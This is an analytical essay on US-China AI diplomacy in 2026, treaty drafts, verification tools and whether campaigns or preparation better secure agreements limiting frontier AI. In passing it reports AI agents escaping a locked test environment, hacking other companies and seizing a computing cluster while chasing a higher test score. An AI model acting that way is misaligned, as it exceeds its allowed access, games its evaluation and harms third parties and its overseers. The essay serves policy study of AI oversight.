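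Serious diplomacy began in May 2026, when Trump visited Xi in Beijing a few weeks after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. According to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the two leaders agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

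The year's best-known appeals came after that. On 4 June, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow frontier development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said afterwards that the company might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

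The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems themselves. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

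By September some of the signatories were asking for more. In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that governments needed to make international coordination a top priority. Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who backed him. On 23 September, Amodei told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity.

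Xi was in Washington that same week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to its rival. Three days later he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* adds that he had called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax".

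On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the talks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of experts, so the November dialogue may have consisted of the leaders' meeting and any related work by officials.

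Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Earlier that day, Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports. The next day he said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent announced the understanding on human control of military AI.

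### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for G20 leaders to adopt at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles: humans should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards for discussion.

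None of the principles would limit training, although independent assessment could make it easier to introduce the inspections that a limit would need. A G20 summit is a routine window in Howlett's sense, with a date known a year ahead. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, so a year should be enough for a text that demands about as much. Burnham himself said that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

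The G20 is poorly placed to agree on the compact. Its foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October and could not agree on a joint text, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. The United States had to issue its own summary, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. The leaders do not meet in Miami until 14–15 December, so as of 5 December the G20 had made no decision on the compact. When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could bring the United States and China together on supervising AI, he said that it "feels challenging", according to Hornung's *Burnham*.

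### How serious were Trump and Xi?

Trump gave the clearest expression of interest after Shenzhen. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if regulation was going to "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Xi's position is less clear, since most public information about the understanding comes from American officials. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints this next to Bessent's version, which is more specific. Xi's words are compatible with an agreement on military AI but don't confirm one.

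But Trump had rejected joint governance in September and robust regulation on the day he met Xi. He may say whatever suits his audience, or he may be willing to accept a few shared precautions but not anything that slows American companies. Bessent drew this second distinction explicitly. Asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win, he called the AI race and the military understanding "two very different" matters. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, similarly described the American approach as managing risks jointly while Washington keeps its lead.

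The second explanation fits better, because the narrow commitments have lasted. Trump dismissed joint governance four days after the September summit, yet his treasury secretary kept preparing the dialogue and the leaders returned to the subject in November. Trump would have had little reason to do that if he had only wanted to be polite to a guest. But no one has yet had to give anything up for these commitments. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government also tightened its controls on advanced chips in overseas data centres to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely.

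The more demanding signs of a window are mostly missing. AI was on the agenda of three summits, but neither government has published a draft text or criteria for what counts as a serious incident. The US delegation's leader has the authority to negotiate, but he is a treasury secretary, not a technical expert. Xi has warned about losing control of AI, but Trump has called such fears a hoax. Zartman's theory also requires the belief that neither side can win safely. Trump, who said on his return from Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", shows little sign of believing this.

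### Different windows for different agreements

Whether 2026 is a window depends on which agreement is being considered, because leaders can be serious about a hotline but uninterested in a treaty. The table gives a judgement for each of the main candidate agreements as of 5 December.

| Agreement | Progress so far | What a push could change | Is it a window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments have agreed to set one up | Which incidents to report, and how quickly | Yes, for the terms |
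| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects one | Whether it covers unreleased models | Probably |
| Human control of military AI | Announced by the United States only | Whether the leaders put it in writing and define it | Probably |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | Whether the text includes real independent checks | Possibly, in 2027 |
| Limits on training, such as CHARTS | No proposal from either government | Very little while Trump refuses to slow down | No |

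A campaign for an incident channel would now make little difference, because the two governments are already setting one up. But as Berkowitz noted, nobody had settled what would trigger it. Officials on both sides need an answer, so people who have worked one out could still have some influence. GCSP suggests triggers that include the theft of model weights, cyberattacks an AI system carries out by itself, and a significant loss of control, with a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. New York State has already adopted a similar deadline for companies.

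The military understanding is open in a different way, because Bessent described two different versions of it. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing its target. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Frudd reports that in September the US defence department announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which the second version would hardly affect.

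A written text would have to choose between the two versions, and the leaders have shown that they can produce a text quickly. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on reducing nuclear risks. Biden and Xi's 2024 commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but it appeared in a statement. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but so far weaker, because it has not been written down. The leaders' next chance to write it down will be in Miami, where the Straits Times reports that they are expected to meet again.

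For restraint on development, however, Guest's estimates give a hard push only about a 5% chance of producing a signed CHARTS within two and a half years, even if elites in both countries were thoroughly alarmed. They aren't that alarmed, so U for that period is almost certainly below the five-point threshold. A longer deadline would raise the figure, but it would also leave more time for the window to close.

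The main argument for a more hopeful view is that restraint could grow out of narrower agreements. GCSP points out that governments built up the rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance from limited, practical measures. It also finds some agreement on which models deserve scrutiny. South Korean law, a Chinese technical framework and a draft American bill all use a threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told Reuters before the September talks that the two sides might begin by defining a frontier model. A shared definition would help them draft a limit faster if they ever wanted one, but it wouldn't make them want one. Narrow agreements also don't always lead to broader ones, as the Chernobyl conventions show.

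The year 2026 would be a doubtful case in the earlier loose count of great-power openings since 1945. Two heads of government seem to have endorsed a new kind of limit on military technology, but nobody has published a specific proposal. The year would not belong in the strict count, because the limit doesn't clearly restrict anything either side is doing.

Whether the window counts as exceptional also depends on how likely it looked beforehand. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of it at the end of 2024, when Trump's incoming team had shown little interest in continuing the dialogue with China. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have put the chance of the US and Chinese presidents agreeing on AI guardrails within two years below 10%. By late July 2026, when Reuters had reported plans for the September talks, that estimate would have been much too low. For someone planning in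 2024, 2026 is plausibly an exceptional window for narrow US-China agreements, though it is not one for CHARTS.

### What opened the window

The appeals of June, July and September 2026 can't have caused the decision to start talks, because Trump and Xi had already made it in May. The letters of 2023 and 2025 came early enough to influence it, and they may have made officials more familiar with the idea of an agreement. But Trump took office after the first of these letters and began by cancelling Biden's policy, which suggests the letters had little effect on him.

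Specialists on US-China technology relations give more weight to Mythos. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that the model's limited release at least partly drove the momentum before the May summit. Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. This worry gave Beijing its own reason to talk about cyberattacks and crisis communication, one that American campaigners could not have created.

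The release of Mythos was an outside event for campaign groups and diplomats but a deliberate action by Anthropic, which also chose to restrict access because of what the model could do. Anthropic wanted governments to take AI risk seriously, and the system it built frightened them. Nothing suggests that it released Mythos with that aim, but its products may have influenced the two governments more than its essays did.

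The two presidents were meeting because of a trade war, not because of Mythos or the letters. In October 2025 in Busan, Trump and Xi had agreed to a truce that covered American export controls and Chinese rare earths, and each later meeting in 2026 dealt with tariffs, farm goods or investment. Bessent led the US side on both trade and AI. The two governments seem to have added AI to meetings they were already holding, which is what Howlett calls a spillover window. If the trade war had continued at full force, the same fear of Mythos might have led only to tighter chip controls.

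Most likely, then, the May summit was held because of trade diplomacy, and AI was on the agenda because of a jump in capabilities. This explanation rests partly on outside experts' interpretations. None of the officials who prepared the summit has fully explained why AI was included.

The order of events is less helpful for the later steps. The September agreement on an incident channel came after both OpenAI's disclosure and the employees' letter, but the idea was older than the July incident. Before Trump went to Beijing in May, Fudan University was already reporting hopes that the summit would produce a formal communication mechanism on AI. The channel resembles a response to the disclosure because it deals with incidents and not with the pace of development, and the July incident may have made it seem more urgent.

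The employees asked for work on tools for pacing AI development, and nothing in the September announcements matches that request. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 30% chance that the letter influenced the agreement, and thinks the announcements would mention such tools half the time if it had and 5% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the absence of any mention lowers the 30% to about 18%. The letter could still have had an influence that doesn't show in the text, for instance by making officials more willing to meet.

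In November, Trump went from refusing to work with Xi on AI to announcing joint guardrails, and too many things could explain the change to single out one. In the intervening weeks, voters had turned against data centres in the midterm elections, a string of technology outages had hit the United States, and Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director. A spying scandal had forced out the head of Nvidia, who had done much to shape the president's approach to China. Amodei also published detailed principles for AI legislation in November. Xi may also have asked Trump to cooperate. KJZZ connects the announcement with the pressure over the outages.

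The evidence that appeals failed is stronger than the evidence that they succeeded. On the morning of 29 September, after the employees' letter, Amodei's call for a slowdown and his speech at the UN, Trump repeated that he wouldn't work with Xi on governing AI. He was due to meet Amodei and other technology executives later that day. Lobbying Congress had not produced a law by then either. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to return to them after the elections. By contrast, the administration had acted quickly over the summer when a hacking incident was linked to China. The Washington Examiner reports that the administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide.

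The executives and the public may still have helped create the conditions for a window. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. Letters, speeches and news of AI agents that hacked other companies could all have contributed to those figures. As with the nuclear freeze movement, the same developments may have influenced the employees, the public and the White House separately.

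### How the first window helped the British proposal

Burnham gave a parliamentary committee unusually direct testimony about his reasons. He said the AI Security Institute had written to warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it remained highly uncertain. He also cited an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and said there had been more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to call Altman.

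Those calls can't have put AI on Britain's G20 agenda. On 22 September, before both the calls and the cyberattack, The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reported that Burnham was expected to make AI a theme of the British presidency. The calls might have affected what he proposed, since the compact's call for independent assessment resembles the legislation Amodei had outlined that month. But Burnham's institute also supports independent evaluation, as do many researchers with no connection to Anthropic.

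Britain founded the institute during the first window, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2024 Leicht predicted that such bodies would have a lot of influence when the next window opened, and in Britain this one did. The people who argued for it in 2023 did not get a limit on training, but they helped create an adviser that a prime minister quoted three years later. Its influence does not reach Washington or Beijing, and even in Britain it depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. The Business Times cites reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute.

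### Evidence that could settle the question

Historians will eventually have diaries, memos and drafts, as they do for Harding and Reagan. Some of the evidence could appear much sooner, through interviews, congressional hearings or the texts the leaders sign. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Evidence | If letters and lobbying mattered | If capabilities and incidents mattered | If trade diplomacy mattered |
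|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Positions change soon after an appeal, with no incident nearby | Positions change within days of a model release or a breach | AI rises and falls with the tariff talks |
| Officials' testimony | They recall particular meetings or arguments that changed their advice | They recall intelligence briefings and technical tests | They recall needing an easy success for a summit |
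| Draft texts | Wording or mechanisms from a letter or a company's proposal | Terms about cyberattacks, theft of models and notification | AI clauses traded against chips, tariffs or rare earths |
| Chinese behaviour | Beijing responds to Chinese scientists or companies that made similar appeals | Beijing acts after testing its own exposure | Beijing offers AI talks in return for economic concessions |

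Dated drafts would be the most revealing, because different drafting histories could have produced the same published agreement. If an American draft from before 28 July already contained the incident channel in its final form, neither the employees' letter nor, probably, OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had much to do with it. If a phrase about pacing appeared in August and negotiators removed it in September, the letter had reached the people writing the text, but somebody then overruled them.

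Testimony needs more caution, not least because company leaders have reasons to exaggerate their access. An official who says a letter mattered is more believable if a memo from the time mentions the letter, or if the official opposed what it asked for. Interviewers could also ask what the official had been expecting before the letter appeared.

The Miami summit offers a small test. Before 14 December, forecasters could record how likely they think Trump and Xi are to issue a written commitment on military AI, define the incidents that the channel covers, or mention limits on training. If a major incident or a new appeal comes first, they could update their forecasts before the leaders meet. The size of the change would show how much weight they gave the event at the time.

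## Whether to wait, prepare or try to open a window

In 2023, Guest proposed that about eight of the roughly 100 people in his field work on international agreements in ordinary times, and 20 to 30 if an exceptional window opened. He was unsure of both figures, and his 90% range for the first was four to twelve. He chose 20 to 30 by weighing the better odds of a larger push against the other work people would have to drop. He also thought a push for CHARTS made sense only if a large part of the field joined, which may be why he proposed no level between the two.

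Under this rule, people wait for a window and then respond to it. If they can also open one, some of the eight could work on that. The field might even have to grow to 20 or 30 people before the window opens, because opening a window could take as many people as using one. That would take much more labor. If windows open once every 20 years on average and last two years, growing from eight people to 25 only during windows adds an average of 17 person-years of work per decade. Keeping all 25 campaigning throughout adds 170 person-years per decade.

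Guest's eight did not include people who develop ways to monitor computing power, because their work also has other uses. He was keener on that work than on any other preparation he considered.

### A model of the choice

A simple model can compare opening windows with preparing for them. Let r be the arrival rate of windows, s the chance that a window leads to an agreement, and H the number of years in which an agreement would still be useful. The expected number of successful windows is r × s × H, so by the same reasoning as in the arrival-rate model:

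P(agreement within H years) ≈ 1 − exp(−r·s·H)

The table sets H to ten years. An r of 0.05 is close to the strict count of great-power openings, and an s of 0.15 is about what Guest's forecasts imply if talks typically take two years. With Guest's own figure of four years, s would be about 0.06 and the starting chance only 3%.

| Case | r | s | Chance of an agreement in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
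| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.15 | 7% |
| Windows open twice as often | 0.10 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Each window is twice as likely to succeed | 0.05 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.30 | 26% |

The formula multiplies r by s, so effort should go wherever it produces the larger proportional gain. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.06 (20%) helps more than raising s from 0.15 to 0.17 (13%). Raising either one also makes raising the other more valuable. Doubling r adds about 7 percentage points when s is 0.15, but about 12 when s is 0.30.

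If each person who prepares raises s by 15% of its starting value, the best way for eight people to divide their time depends on how much each person who campaigns raises r.

| Rise in r per campaigner | Best split | Chance with that split | Chance if all eight prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 campaign, 4 prepare | 17% | 15% |
| 10% | 2 campaign, 6 prepare | 16% | 15% |
| 5% | All prepare | 15% | 15% |

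In these invented cases, the best split does at most about two points better than having everyone prepare. The split matters much more if campaigning is several times as effective as preparing, but the history of arms control gives outsiders little reason to expect that. Outsiders have seldom opened a window between great powers without an ally in office. Halving the length of negotiations, by contrast, could more than double s. A research institute will therefore usually achieve more by preparing. A president who can propose talks, or a company that can show governments an alarming test result, may have more influence on r.

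### What the model leaves out

H, the number of useful years left, is unknown. If it is only three, the starting chance falls to 2%, and a four-year verification project would finish too late to raise it. A short horizon favours quick preparation and campaigns that could work soon.

The model also treats r and s as separate. A campaign that frightens governments might open a window in which they trust each other less than usual, which would raise r but lower s. Preparation can raise both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that effective verification has helped bring about agreements before. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, better monitoring likewise makes some agreements possible that no leader could have accepted earlier.

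The formula counts every agreement equally, including useless ones and ones that governments would have signed without any help. It also has each extra person adding the same amount, whereas Guest thought a small push might hardly be worth making. If that is also true of campaigns to open windows, two campaigners out of eight could achieve nothing, and the field should assign either many people to campaigning or none.

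### Drafts written in advance

In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. A full American-led draft had been ready for years, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with speeding up the deal once one became politically possible. They recommend similar drafts for AI. Governments would settle the core beforehand, including the scope, the main obligations and the general approach to compliance. Negotiators could then choose from a set of modules to suit the crisis, and existing bodies would handle as much enforcement as possible. Officials can work on such a text in calm times because agreeing on its wording doesn't commit anyone to sign it.

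The drafts could define red lines and set a response for when one is crossed, such as reporting the threat if somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon. Some responses would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks that involve AI.

Leicht would keep proposals "in the drawer" too, but he wants them to be narrow. He expects leaders to make the decisions themselves, in emergency meetings at two in the morning with hastily gathered advisers. He complains that most existing proposals assume a long period of institution-building first. He would rather people listed many possible triggers and wrote a small remedy for each, in the language of the officials who would use it, so that a leader could adopt one clause and ignore the others. His best precedent is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear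 programme. It dealt with one danger from one country, won Chinese and Russian support and mostly secured Iran's compliance, though it didn't last.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much more ambitious. Its full draft text would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. By 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, taking about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on computing power.

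No leader is likely to adopt all of that in one night, and MIRI concedes that the political will doesn't exist. But a full draft shows which parts depend on each other. A limit on training, for example, does little unless inspectors know where the chips are, and someone choosing clauses in a hurry could easily miss that. MIRI also provides a staged version that would be easier to use in part. It begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

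Few drafts explain how the restrictions would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would count as achieved. The treaties mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early. Finke proposes a five-year limit on training. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

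A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took roughly that long. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, the members would have time to respond before it caught up. A government that is unsure about AI may be more willing to sign an agreement it can leave, so work on exit terms could raise s as well as improve the agreement.

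### Verification tools, mandates and channels

The employees' letter of July 2026 says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Two years earlier, Scher and Thiergart similarly found that the vast majority of verification methods would need years of research before anyone could use them. Projects that have to start early include protecting model weights against theft and building data centres that rival governments both trust.

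Other methods could be ready sooner. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology, provided governments let them in. Engineers could also limit how fast data moves in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips could run a finished model but not join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. A tamper-proof processor that monitors a chip's activity might take less than two years to design and test, and technicians could then add it to chips already in use.

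A government frightened enough to negotiate would probably spend far more on verification than anyone spends now, so work that money can speed up might wait. It makes more sense to start with projects that take years regardless of funding, and with simple methods that officials could learn to trust before a crisis. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites two such projects from nuclear arms control: Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988.

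The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed 23 preparatory measures in August 2026. It wants the US government's AI testing centre to lead a verification consortium with industry, which would build hardware for trials and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the US-China dialogue used to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. It chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

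Seven of the 23, however, are meant to extend the American lead, partly through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make monitoring easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. But Beijing may see these controls as a sign that Washington wants to win, which could make an agreement harder to reach even if it would be easier to monitor.

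Institutions also need authority before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and fund it. Governments would define in advance which events activate emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system, and courts could review their use. Because companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail, they would build shutdown mechanisms and keep emergency lines open to officials.

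Private channels between rival governments could then carry proposals that neither side would make in public. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a first step toward this. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it has no verification or enforcement.

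Preparation can also improve the decisions leaders make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Robert Kennedy's belief that, in the 13-day Cuban missile crisis, the president's advisers would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours. Officials who have already rehearsed the options need less time to reject the bad ones.

### How a campaign could backfire

Trying to open a window carries risks that quiet preparation mostly avoids. In the model, a campaign that raises r by 20% slightly lowers the chance of an agreement if it also lowers s by 20% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) or brings the point of no return forward from ten years to eight.

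Lost credibility would lower s. In 2017 campaigners against autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. Guest reports, second-hand, that it put off some American officials. The film may have won over more people than it alienated, but a later push would depend on officials. Campaigners can reduce the risk by making only claims that later evidence is likely to support. It may also help if the experts who advise governments work for different organisations from the people who make the films.

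Partisan backlash is a particular danger in the United States, where ratifying a treaty would need votes from both parties. A campaign that wins over one party but antagonises the other could raise the issue's profile while making ratification impossible. So far the public isn't split along party lines. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans, including a majority in each party, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

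But people can give that answer because they worry about jobs or electricity, without wanting any bargain with China. IFP fears that public anger will lead to badly reasoned measures, such as a general ban on new data centres. A ban in one country could weaken the case for an agreement, because its government would have less to offer in exchange for the other country's restraint.

Alarm can also speed up a race. Campaigners can't persuade a government that AI could be catastrophic without also persuading it that AI will be powerful, and some officials will take in only the second point. Guest warned that raising awareness would gain no time if it prompted a crash project. Alarming only one developer is unlikely to gain time either, since no laboratory thinks it can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios. The best precaution is to present the danger together with a way for both sides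 to reduce it, which again requires a proposal prepared in advance.

The last risk is that leaders under pressure may sign a weak agreement, announce that they have dealt with the problem and move on. They may also sign a harmful one. Leicht's example is the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators ignored expert advice because it conflicted with the public's desire to punish Germany. An expiry date like Finke's would limit the damage from either mistake by forcing governments to review the agreement. But companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the final year preparing to race ahead.

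Campaigning may still be worthwhile despite these risks, but only if it raises r enough to offset them. If a campaign is likely to reduce s by a tenth, it has to raise r by just over 11% to break even.

### Whether restraint would itself do harm

All of this assumes that an agreement to restrain AI would be good. IFP stresses that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for disease. MIRI's draft would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and it lists the drawbacks: lost benefits, damage to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

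MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks racing towards superintelligence is even riskier. It argues that the danger of authoritarianism is far greater without an agreement. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, a handful of people might hold unprecedented power with little public oversight. MIRI also thinks that waiting until the danger is obvious would not work, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

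How convincing this is depends largely on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, and that a delay would halve the risk of human extinction. If that risk is 10%, the figure MIRI uses to argue for a halt, halving it would save an expected 400 million of the people alive today, which would justify a delay of more than 60 years. If the risk is 0.01%, halving it would save an expected 400,000, which would justify less than a month. Counting future generations as well would favour delay, while counting the benefits of AI other than longer lives would favour speed.

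IFP proposes a middle course. Governments would define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and intervene only if companies crossed those thresholds. They would then encourage companies to move chips and staff from that research into safety work and new applications. AI might still improve faster than it does today. This approach would sacrifice much less than MIRI's halt, but it relies on officials recognising the threshold in time, which MIRI thinks they can't do.

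Preparing a treaty favors those who want restraint, because a treaty that is ready to sign is more likely to be signed. Someone who thinks restraint would be a disaster therefore has a reason to oppose even the drafting. IFP answers that a frightened public will demand action anyway, and that governments without a careful plan will adopt a crude one. This is a good argument for preparing several options, including mild ones, but a weaker one for preparing only a halt.

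### Hoping for a disaster

People who think that only a disaster will move governments to act may start to hope for one. Wilkinson and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for an AI crisis, say explicitly that they don't consider crises desirable. It is possible to prepare for a crisis without wanting one, as hospitals do when they plan for train crashes.

The choice is difficult for someone who could prevent a small disaster but suspects that letting it happen would prevent a larger one. For example, an engineer might find a flaw in a system that runs a city's ambulances and wonder whether a public failure would finally lead to a treaty. Staying silent might let a few people die now and save millions later, but with s at 0.15, even a disaster that was certain to open a window would produce no agreement 85% of the time. Many disasters open no window at all, and some make rivals compete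 harder. The engineer would be accepting certain deaths for a small and very uncertain chance of a benefit, without the consent of the people put at risk.

A further, practical objection is that an organisation whose plans depend on a catastrophe has a motive to exaggerate incidents and neglect prevention. Officials who noticed this would stop trusting its warnings. Finke identifies a related temptation within an agreement. If governments would relax the limits only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

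Reporting near misses is a more honest way to change minds. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, they also took over one of the company's own computing clusters, according to IFP. The escape alarmed people in the industry, though nobody died. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents. Laws that require such reports and protect whistleblowers would give governments more of these warnings and help prevent accidents.

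Realistic exercises could have some of the same effect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. American and Chinese officials could work through such scenarios together in their existing dialogue.
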